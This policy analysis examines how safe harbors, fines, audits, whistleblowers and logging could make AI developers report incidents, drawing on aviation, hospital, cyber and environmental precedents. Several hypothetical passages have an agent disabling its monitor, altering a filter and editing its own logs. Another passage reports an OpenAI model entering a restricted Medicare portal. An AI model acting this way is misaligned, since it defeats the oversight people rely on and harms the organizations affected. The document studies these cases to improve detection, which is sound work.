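A company that reports its failures candidly can look worse than a competitor that hides them, and it gives information to people who may sue or fine it. Lawmakers can reduce these risks with a safe harbor, a rule that shields a party from a specified legal consequence if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. How well a safe harbor works depends on which risk it removes.

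### What each protection removes

In the economic model, a company that reports an incident pays a penalty, r, and bears a collateral cost, L, which includes lawsuits and lost customers. Most protections reduce only part of r or part of L.

| Protection | What it does | Cost it lowers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced penalty | Charges companies that confess less than those that are caught | r | All of L |
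| Use immunity | Bars the report itself as evidence against the reporter | Lawsuits (part of L), and r if regulators have no other proof | The same facts, proved from other records |
| Legal privilege | Keeps the analysis behind a report out of court | Lawsuits | Logs and other existing records |
| Exemption from public-records law | Stops outsiders from getting the agency's copy | Bad publicity (part of L) | Lawsuits by people who already know |
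| Removal of identities | Lets the agency publish lessons without names | Bad publicity and personal blame | Guesswork, which is easy in a small industry |
| Full immunity from suit | Stops victims from suing over the incident | Lawsuits, completely | Lost customers, and losses that victims now bear themselves |

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose agent slowed a clinic booking server, expected to lose $500,000 by reporting and $300,000 by staying silent. Suppose the $500,000 consists of $250,000 in claims from the clinics and the patient, $150,000 in lost business, and $100,000 in legal fees and the expense of dealing with other agencies. Suppose also that use immunity would cut the claims to $150,000, because the clinics would have to prove their case from logs, and that confidentiality would prevent all the lost business.

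| Protection for those who report | Cost of reporting | Does Larkfield report? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | No |
| Use immunity | $400,000 | No |
| Confidentiality | $350,000 | No |
| Use immunity and confidentiality | $250,000 | Yes |
| Full immunity from suit | $250,000 | Yes |

Staying silent costs Larkfield $300,000 in every row because the protections apply only to companies that report. Reporting costs Larkfield the same amount in the last two rows, but under full immunity the clinics and the patient receive nothing instead of $150,000. The table leaves out a reduced penalty because r is already zero under the state AI laws.

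A stronger form of use immunity also bars evidence that investigators found because of what the person told them. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under this kind of immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses. In practice, this protection could come close to full immunity. If Larkfield's report had it, the company could argue that the clinics knew to ask for its logs only because of the report.

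### NASA's reporting system for pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their own airline, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program the next year to collect such reports. Pilots had reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead.

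The system's main terms are these:

- Reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.
- NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. It returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
- If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who filed within 10 days. It can still record that a violation occurred.
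- The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders.

A pilot risks almost nothing by filing a report with NASA, because NASA doesn't alert the FAA. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, has a 5% chance of the FAA taking action, and would lose $10,000 from a suspension. If filing spares the pilot that loss, the report is worth $500 on average and takes perhaps half an hour to write. When Larkfield reports to a state, by contrast, the government receiving the report can act on it.

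The technology company TinyFish (2026) puts the total at over a million reports and says no reporter's identity has ever been compromised. That record doesn't show what share of their mistakes pilots report, or how many they would report without the waiver. Most of the reports also concern close calls that hurt nobody, so pilots rarely have to worry about victims suing them.

People can report readily when they have little to fear. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, compared with the 14% of patient harm that reached American hospitals' incident systems in 2008. Bird strikes are seldom anyone's fault, but they are also easy to notice, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the lack of blame.

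An AI version of NASA's system would suit Larkfield's engineer better than it would suit Larkfield. She could describe the old password to an independent body without telling her employer or the state, and other developers could check for the same weakness. But if the agent had reached the clinics' server and put a patient in hospital, the system's protections would not cover her report, just as NASA's do not cover a pilot's report of an accident.

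### Privilege for hospitals' analysis

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects some of what hospitals write about their mistakes. A hospital can sign up with a patient safety organization, an outside body that collects reports from many hospitals and advises them. Material that the hospital prepares for and sends to this organization becomes "patient safety work product". Plaintiffs can't obtain it or use it as evidence, and public-records laws don't apply to it. The hospital can't punish an employee for reporting to the organization in good faith.

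Courts can still obtain medical records, bills and anything else the hospital keeps separately from protected material. Prosecutors can use protected material only if a judge privately reviews it and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime that they can't reasonably get elsewhere.

Courts have disagreed about whether the federal privilege covers incident reports that state law also requires. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court refused to let a state regulator see medication error reports from the pharmacy chain Walgreens. Kentucky's Supreme Court decided in 2014 that the privilege didn't cover reports that state rules required a hospital to produce. Two years later it narrowed that decision, allowing hospitals to keep the material protected if they met their state obligations another way.

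Florida's dispute was sharper because voters had amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of adverse medical incidents. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court held, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, that the federal law didn't protect records that Florida required hospitals to keep. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Federal guidance from 2016 had also excluded documents made to meet an external requirement from protection.

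Under these rulings, a hospital has a reason to keep two files, a short one that meets the state's requirements and may end up in court, and a candid one for the patient safety organization. This could work for AI too, since the state would learn promptly what had happened and an independent body would learn why. But lawyers have to predict which file a court will order disclosed, and the lawyers who handle cyberattacks have responded to similar uncertainty by putting less in writing.

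The law's effect on candor is unclear. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and almost all of those hospitals found it valuable. But hospitals were still missing about half of patient harm in October 2018, nearly ten years after the law's main rules took effect. These figures can't show whether the privilege helped without a comparison to similar hospitals that lacked it.

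### Protection for compulsory cyber reports

CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, is a closer model for AI because it protects reports that companies have to make. It requires operators of important services such as power and water to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a significant cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

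In return, the act gives them several protections:

- Nobody can sue a company merely because it submitted a report.
- Courts and regulators can't use the report as evidence, and plaintiffs can't obtain it through discovery. The same applies to documents created solely to prepare it.
- Regulators generally can't penalize a company using information they got only from its report.
- Public-records laws don't apply to the report, and submitting it doesn't waive any legal privilege the company already had.

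A company can lose much of this protection by not reporting, which gives it a reason to report before CISA asks. CISA can demand information from a company that hasn't reported and, if it gets no adequate answer, issue a subpoena. It can then pass what it learns to prosecutors and regulators.

CIRCIA protects supporting documents only if they were created solely for CISA. The report by Capital One's investigators would not qualify, because they wrote it partly to help the bank repair its defenses. CIRCIA therefore makes it safer to notify the government, but a company could still fear putting that kind of analysis in writing, which is the larger problem Schwarcz and colleagues found in their interviews with lawyers.

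CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the act's October 2025 deadline for a final rule, and moved its target to May 2026. Companies have no duty to report until a final rule takes effect, so the protections have had little or no time to affect behavior.

### Does protection make people more candid?

The best test of these protections outside aviation comes from American environmental law. Starting with Oregon in 1993, more than 20 states passed laws that made companies' environmental self-audits privileged, gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed and corrected, or did both. Researchers could compare companies in states with and without these laws.

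In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied disclosures to a federal program that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if their state gave them immunity from prosecution for what they revealed. This is fairly direct evidence that protection increases reporting, although states that offered immunity may have differed from the others in ways the study couldn't measure.

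But a 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant difference in how much companies audited themselves between states with and without the laws. Both findings could be true if immunity persuades companies to disclose violations they already know about but doesn't make them look for more. Guerrero and Innes, however, found that pollution fell under laws granting privilege and limited immunity, and they attribute the fall to more auditing. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) cast doubt on the value of more auditing, finding that audits by Michigan factories had no significant effect on long-term compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

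#### Apology laws

Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. Legislators hoped that doctors would talk more openly after a mistake and that fewer patients would then sue. The laws are a form of use immunity, though many protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault.

*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) compared malpractice claims in states with and without apology laws. It used eight years of records from an insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The records included claims that ended without payment, which public data leave out. Among doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. For surgeons, they made no substantial difference to either.

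The most likely explanation is that an apology tells patients something they didn't know. A patient who learns that a doctor made a mistake can hire a lawyer and find other evidence, even though the apology is inadmissible. Surgical patients may be more likely to realize on their own that something went wrong. Larkfield's clinics are more like patients who wouldn't learn of a mistake without an apology, because they know that their server slowed down but not why. Use immunity would keep Larkfield's report out of court, but a clinic that learned of the report could still look for the logs.

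*Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) reached a more favorable conclusion, that apology laws led to faster settlements and lower payments for the most serious injuries. But it used a national database that records only claims ending in a payment, so it couldn't show whether more patients had sued and lost.

Neither study counted apologies. The increase in lawsuits found by McMichael and colleagues is discouraging evidence about the laws' side effects, but it doesn't show that the laws failed to increase candor. It could even mean that the laws worked as intended and doctors admitted more mistakes.

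#### Candor without legal protection

A hospital can also reduce the legal risk of candor by offering compensation. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering to pay when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across the state during part of the period. A 2018 study of Massachusetts hospitals with similar programs did use comparison hospitals and found that liability did not worsen at any participating hospital.

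These programs may work because they give the patient both an explanation and money, whereas an apology law provides neither. If Larkfield told the clinics what happened and offered to pay for the lost day, the claims against it might total less than the $250,000 it fears, and it would need less protection from the state.

### Proposals for AI developers

A 2024 paper by a group led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposed a reporting framework that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* summarizes the paper, which also suggested removing developers' identities from damaging reports. The Kolt paper's most unusual idea was a bond that developers would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Most proposals make reporting less damaging to the company, but the bond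 would give even a company with no fear of discovery a financial reason to report. Someone would still have to notice bad faith before withholding the money.

A year later Bommasani and colleagues, writing for California's governor, warned that even mandatory systems can have low compliance, citing the reporting of vaccine reactions. They thought such systems might work better when combined with safe harbors or other incentives, or when they covered risks that companies wanted to know about. The report describes in more detail a safe harbor for outside researchers, whom developers can ban from their services for testing a model's safety, but it doesn't set out terms for protecting developers. Protecting those researchers would raise p, the chance that a hidden flaw is discovered, without changing what a developer loses by reporting it.

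SB 53, which California passed that autumn, makes reports confidential but does not grant use immunity. It also lets large developers confidentially submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. In Larkfield's example, reporting with confidentiality alone still costs $50,000 more than not reporting.

#### What the industry wants

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. In it, the Forum distinguishes compulsory reports to a government from voluntary exchanges among companies. It argues that voluntary sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, and it calls for clearer legal protection.

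Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures.

It also recommends that near misses go mainly through voluntary channels, and it warns against rules under which sharing information triggers a duty to report. The warning is reasonable if it means that describing a vulnerability to other developers shouldn't create a new reporting duty. But it would be a loophole if a company could avoid an existing duty by sharing the incident with its competitors first. A statute could provide that sharing neither creates nor removes a reporting duty.

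GovAI, by contrast, wants to make near-miss reporting mandatory. It would pair its pilot safe harbor with independent investigations, require developers to plan repairs, and have someone check that the repairs were made. This is more demanding than the industry's proposal because a company would get legal protection but lose control of the investigation.

Another industry effort, an incident-reporting framework called SAFE, does not yet include a safe harbor for companies that disclose incidents. According to TinyFish, more than 120 organizations support the framework, which was still a draft in August 2026. It lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve after an incident involving an AI agent. Reports would go to the alliance behind SAFE, which has no power to waive a government's penalties.

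#### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new official in the Commerce Department. Any loss of control of a model would count, even if nobody was hurt, so Larkfield would find it harder to argue that its episode wasn't reportable.

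The reporting section would give developers some protection from publicity but almost none from lawsuits. The official would have to keep the reports secure and limit access to staff who needed them. But the section doesn't bar anyone from using a report as evidence or offer reduced penalties. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports, and those who did could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. The section also doesn't address whether a state's public-records law would apply to its attorney general's copy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no legal shield for reports either.

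Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is slightly too harsh for critical safety incidents, which any member of the public, and so presumably any employee, could report through the confidential channel. Trahan has since revised the bill, and it would no longer override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December.

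The SAFE AI Act, which is unrelated to the industry framework, could make the problem worse. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, says the act would require incident reports and impose civil penalties, but doesn't mention protection for the reports. Transformer reports that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others.

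Such liability would encourage developers to prevent incidents but make them less willing to report. If it doubled the claims against Larkfield to $500,000, reporting would cost $750,000, while staying silent would cost 20% of $1.75 million, or $350,000. The advantage of silence would grow from $200,000 to $400,000. A legislature that adds liability therefore has a stronger reason to add use immunity.

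Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model, according to Transformer. Under such a law, a developer might worry less about being sued by the clinics than about a report delaying its next release. Use immunity against private plaintiffs wouldn't address that worry, so the approving agency would have to explain how it would treat developers that reported promptly.

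### Victims, reckless companies and the public

Protecting a report takes evidence away from the people the incident hurt if the company would have reported anyway. The usual argument that victims lose nothing, because the report wouldn't exist without protection, holds only for companies that would otherwise have stayed silent. Suppose 100 companies have incidents, and 30 would report without protection and 60 with it. Protection gives the state 30 more reports, but victims of the 30 companies that would have reported anyway lose a document they could have used. Better enforcement makes this tradeoff worse, because more companies would report without protection.

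Lawmakers can reduce that loss by requiring the company to tell victims what happened and preserve its logs. Victims then know whom to sue and can prove the facts from other records. But they still lose a convenient admission, and a clinic with no technical staff, for example, may struggle to interpret very long logs.

A second worry is that a reckless company could escape responsibility by reporting an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of a proposed regulatory framework, says that the framework's other duties would get their force from liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor. Guerrero and Innes' finding that sweeping immunity raised pollution supports this concern. But the concern applies much less to use immunity, under which a company remains liable for everything a plaintiff can prove from other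 sources.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to judge the regulator. If a state received ten reports about the same weakness and did nothing, journalists might never find out, even if the state published an annual total of reports. An independent auditor with access to the full reports could check what the regulator did with them, though voters would have to trust the auditor. When an incident kills or seriously injures someone, the public's interest in knowing the developer's name probably justifies publishing it, even if this discourages some reports.

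### A narrow safe harbor and three tests

A legislature could combine the more useful features of these designs in six terms:

1. A developer qualifies by reporting within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has happened, and by correcting the report as it learns more.
2. Nobody may use the report, or documents made only to prepare it, as evidence against the developer or its staff, except to prove that the report is false.
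3. Logs, test results and repair tickets remain available to courts and regulators, and the developer must keep them for five years.
4. The agency doesn't release the report to the public. It publishes an account of each incident within six months and names the developer only if someone died or was seriously injured.
5. The developer must promptly warn anyone the incident harmed or exposed to danger, and must repair the cause by an agreed date.
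6. A developer that reports late, but before anyone else raises the incident, keeps the protection and pays a late fee. If someone else raises it first, the developer loses the protection and faces the full fine.

Unlike NASA's system, these terms have no exclusion for reckless conduct. The FAA needs one because it waives penalties, whereas these terms leave a developer fully liable for what it did. Without the exclusion, a developer also doesn't have to guess, in its first 72 hours, how a court will later judge its conduct.

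Suppose the incident was an honest accident, in which Larkfield's engineer followed a checklist that didn't mention the old password. The company reports on the second day and warns the clinics. If the patient's illness was too minor for the agency to publish the company's name, reporting costs $250,000, as in the earlier table, and silence costs $300,000. The safe harbor therefore makes reporting the better choice, but by only $50,000. If a clinic tells a newspaper and Larkfield loses the $150,000 in business after all, reporting costs $400,000, which is $100,000 more than silence.

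The terms work less well when the harm is greater. Suppose the patient died and the claims would total $2 million, or $1.2 million if the report couldn't be used as evidence. The agency would also name Larkfield, which would lose the company the $150,000 in business. Reporting would cost $1.45 million, while staying silent would carry a 20% chance of a $3.25 million loss, for an expected cost of $650,000. Larkfield would report only if the chance of discovery were at least 45%. When the harm is serious, barring reports from evidence in this way cannot make up for a low chance of discovery.

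Suppose testers at Larkfield, an AI company, record its agent disabling its monitor five times, and executives sell the agent anyway. The agent then does the same thing at a clinic, and Larkfield reports the incident on time. The clinic can't quote the report, but Larkfield has to warn the clinic about the incident, and the test records show what the executives knew. Larkfield therefore pays the clinic's claims in full even though it reported, so it may decide not to report at all. If the claims are $1 million with or without the report, and Larkfield's other costs are $100,000 if it reports, reporting costs $1.1 million. If it stays silent, its other costs are $250,000 if it is found out, so with a 36% chance of discovery, silence costs $450,000 on average. The state could get this report by offering full immunity, but executives would then know before the release that they could escape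 the clinic's claims by filing on time.

Larkfield's engineer finds the altered filter on 3 March, but the company's lawyers argue about it until 2 May. Nobody outside the company has noticed. Without the sixth term, reporting now would expose Larkfield to a $1 million fine for missing the deadline, so it would keep quiet. Daily fines give it more reason to stay silent. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a report 57 days after the deadline could bring fines of up to $57 million. If Larkfield thought it had a 20% chance of being found out 40 days later, its expected fine for staying silent would be about $19 million.

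The state can charge a late fee and still get the report. Reporting costs Larkfield $250,000 before the fee and silence costs $300,000, so with a $40,000 fee the company is still better off reporting, though worse off than if it had reported on time. The fee can follow Kaplow and Shavell's rule and increase as discovery becomes more likely. If a clinic's technician had begun tracing the traffic and the chance of discovery had reached 60%, silence would cost Larkfield $900,000. The state could then charge nearly $650,000 and still expect the company to report.

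## Making silence more likely to be discovered

Legal protection achieves little when a company is unlikely to be found out. Under the narrow safe harbor, reporting an honest accident would cost the invented developer Larkfield $250,000, while being found out would cost it $1.5 million, counting the fine, lawsuits and lost business. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, silence costs $75,000 on average, so Larkfield has no financial reason to use the protection.

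In theory, a larger fine could make up for a low chance of discovery. The fine would have to be $4.5 million if the chance were 5%, and $24.5 million if it were 1%. New York's highest fine, $3 million, is enough only if the chance of discovery is above about 7%, and California's $1 million fine is enough only if it is above about 17%. Unless legislatures raise these limits, a state that wants more reports has to make hidden incidents easier to find.

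### Inspections and confessions at the EPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has combined leniency with inspections since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, it reduces or waives penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them within 21 days and correct them, usually within 60 days. Companies must disclose a violation before the EPA would probably have found it. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, so it wouldn't cover an incident that put someone in hospital. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

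Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions*, the study that linked immunity to more disclosure, also found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. A plausible explanation is that managers who have just been inspected expect another inspection. But inspectors also tend to visit plants with problems, and those plants have more to disclose. A 2006 study of the same policy found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased its use.

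Explicit threats may work less well than close observation. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes later research by Short, which found that companies that promised to police themselves complied better only under certain conditions. They were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had made it under threat of punishment.

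Companies were also selective about what they disclosed. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big field, small potatoes*, compared disclosed violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. An AI regulator could likewise receive prompt reports of late filings but none about an agent that disabled its monitor.

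### Did the companies that confessed improve?

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether companies that disclosed violations became safer afterward. In the 2008 working-paper version, they matched each disclosing facility with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This produced a sample of 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared how the disclosing and non-disclosing facilities changed.

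| Change after disclosure, relative to matched facilities | All disclosers | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental and other one-time toxic releases | −20% | −23% | No significant change |
| Inspections | −17% | −23% | No significant change |

Releases fell by about 0.35 a year per facility, from an earlier average of 1.7. Disclosure therefore seems to have been a useful sign of good management, but only at facilities that already had clean records. Inspectors apparently recognized this, although they disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One told Toffel and Short that a facility that made a mistake in one area was probably making mistakes in others, while another said she would be less suspicious of a company that came forward.

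This study uses releases that facilities themselves reported to the EPA, so a drop could partly reflect worse reporting. That seems unlikely for companies that had just begun auditing themselves, since audits should uncover more releases. In a smaller study of 178 chemical plants, emissions followed similar trends whether or not a plant had used the policy, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of a reduction.

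Fewer inspections are a sensible reward for good management, but they also make it safer to stay silent later. If Larkfield had a 20% chance of discovery and a minor disclosure cut it by 23%, the chance would fall to about 15%, below the 17% at which reporting a serious incident becomes worthwhile under California's fine. A regulator could avoid this by rewarding disclosure with lower penalties and keeping inspections at their usual rate.

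### Affected outsiders and the Medicare breach

State inspectors are only one way for an AI incident to come out. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the clinics trace their slow server to Larkfield, a 5% chance that an employee tells the state, and a 10% chance that an outside evaluator finds the altered monitor. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (0.92 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 21%

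Together the three would make Larkfield report, though no single one would be enough. If the agent had never left Larkfield's own systems, no clinic could notice, and the chance would fall to about 15%.

Outsiders can often see that something went wrong without knowing who did it. For example, Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI identified the agents responsible as its own. A developer could make its agents traceable by sending their traffic through registered internet addresses or attaching a digital signature to each request. Anyone affected would then know which developer to contact. An agent that has escaped its controls might also avoid these markers, so the developer also needs a record of outgoing connections that the agent can't alter.

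A breach in Australia shows how long an affected organization can wait for an explanation. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The model had reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

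The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the agency did, when the government revealed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026). Three other government systems were potentially affected. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government was planning a crackdown by November. Its *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra, so officials' handling of the breach has also drawn attention.

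The dates alone don't show why OpenAI took 84 days to give notice of the breach. It may have found the breach late, as it did with several other incidents from June, or found it early and spent the time investigating or deciding what to do. Better monitoring would help in the first case, and a deadline for telling affected organizations would help in the second.

### Employees who tell the state

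An employee can reveal an incident that no outsider could see. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against covered employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkfield's engineer, who works on build software, probably isn't covered, and a contractor wouldn't be either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

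California's general whistleblower law narrows the gap, because it already protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law. The engineer could rely on it if she told the state that Larkfield had failed to file a required report. She would have less protection if the incident was dangerous but fell outside SB 53's narrow threshold, since the company would then have broken no reporting rule. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist.

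Publicity can encourage employees to come forward. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) found that after OSHA, America's workplace-safety regulator, issued a press release about a company's misconduct, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. The effect was larger when the release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing program or got news coverage, and in counties where employees had stronger legal protection. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries.

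This is encouraging evidence that discovery improves safety itself, not just the number of reports. It may apply only partly to AI, because OSHA's tips come from a very large workforce, while perhaps five people at Larkfield know about the altered monitor. The state could still copy the inexpensive part of OSHA's approach by explaining, whenever it announces a case, how employees can report and what protection they have.

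### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a developer's systems could find incidents that employees missed or kept quiet about. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

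OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions. An assessor studying how models reason might never compare a monitor's record with the machine logs, the check that would reveal Larkfield's incident. A delay could also make a finding useless as a warning. These evaluators are also there because the developers agreed to it, whereas bank examiners work for a government that can compel a bank to admit them.

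Expecting outsiders to read its records can lead a company to check them again. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth cybersecurity incident while preparing transcripts for METR. This is one case, but it suggests that outside evaluators could increase the number of incidents a company finds as well as the number it admits.

Evaluators and investigators need records to examine. Anthropic found that incident more than six months after it happened, and a company that kept logs only for the EU AI Act's minimum period might have deleted the evidence by then. Keeping a log also does little good if the agent can edit it, as Larkfield's agent did. A second copy in storage that allows additions but not changes would have preserved the record of what the agent did.

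### Reports that reach the regulator in usable form

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm. The vendor meets whatever visible requirements its customers set, such as documentation, and spends more on prevention only if evidence of harm is likely to lead to a penalty. Customers could gather that evidence, but they have less reason to monitor the product once switching vendors has become expensive.

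A reporting duty provides another source of evidence. In simplified notation, the vendor's effort to prevent harm is

e = (E + μρ) / k

until it reaches the level at which no harm remains. E is the penalty risk from all other evidence, and k measures how quickly prevention becomes expensive. The share of reportable incidents that reach the regulator in usable form is ρ, and μ measures how much penalty risk those reports create. Because the two are multiplied, a duty with severe penalties achieves almost nothing if ρ is close to zero.

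In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, a vendor with no independent audits and customers who can't easily leave has a 37% chance of causing harm. If the government added a reporting duty with μ at 0.2 (a value chosen here for illustration) and every incident reached the regulator in usable form, the chance of harm would fall to 19%. If only 14% of incidents did, the share of patient harm that American hospitals' incident systems recorded in 2008, it would fall only to 35%.

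The model treats ρ as fixed, so it can't explain why companies stay silent or write vague reports, but it is useful for showing the harm their silence causes. Burnat and Davidson find that independent audit rights are the strongest single remedy because such rights work even when customers don't monitor. They warn, however, that an audit can also become a formality. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data.

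### What a company learns when no auditor comes

A regulator with the right to audit may lack the staff to do it. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a company that doesn't know whether its inspector has enough capacity. An inspector with enough capacity can audit more often by trying harder, but even its best efforts sometimes fail to produce an audit. An inspector without enough capacity audits at a low, fixed rate. The company sees only whether an audit happens and whether it finds anything.

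Suppose a capable inspector doing its best audits a company in 40% of periods, and one without capacity does so in 5%. The company initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its inspector lacks capacity, so it expects an audit about 30% of the time. After five periods without an audit, it puts that chance at 81% and expects an audit only 12% of the time, even if the inspector was trying its hardest throughout. Lukyanov shows that after enough missed audits, any company willing to break the rules will do so, and further effort by the inspector won't restore the deterrent unless it produces an audit.

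An audit can interrupt this process even if it finds no violation. In the example, one audit after the five missed periods raises the expected rate from 12% to 28%, because an inspector without capacity would rarely have carried one out. A regulator therefore has a reason to tell companies about audits that found no violation as well as its successful cases.

Guaranteeing a minimum rate of audits also helps. If an inspector without capacity audited 15% of the time and a capable one only 36%, the company would start with the same expectation as before. But after five missed audits, it would still put the chance of an audit at 23%, instead of 12%. A state with a small budget may deter better with a few guaranteed audits a year than with an ambitious program it can't always carry out.

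Lukyanov's result describes what happens after a long enough run of missed audits, and that run may be very long for patient companies. The model also assumes that getting caught ends the relationship between company and inspector, a much harsher penalty than a $1 million fine. But it fits the new AI duties in one respect, because developers have not yet seen a state carry out an audit under them.

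### What greater discovery costs

Logs of an agent's actions also record who instructed it, when and in what words. Larkfield's managers could use them to measure how long engineers work, or to identify who sent an anonymous tip. Employees who expect this may discuss doubts by phone, leaving investigators with less evidence than before. The company could reduce the problem by letting staff search an agent's actions freely but requiring outside approval to search for a named employee.

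Long retention also puts customers' confidential data at risk. If Larkfield's agents handle clinic appointments, their logs contain patients' names, and an intruder could steal five years of records. A legislature could require developers to keep a list of actions and connections for years but the full text for only a few months. Investigators would then lose some of the context for an incident discovered a year later. Evaluators pose a similar risk because they see trade secrets and customer data at competing companies.

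Raising the chance of discovery also gives a company that plans to stay silent a reason to record less. If detailed logs raised that chance from 10% to 30%, they would add $300,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident like Larkfield's. A rule that only forbids deleting logs wouldn't help, because the company could turn detailed logging off. The law would have to specify what developers must record, and a court could assume that any missing required records would have hurt the developer's case. But software failures also destroy logs, so that assumption would sometimes punish a developer that had nothing to hide.
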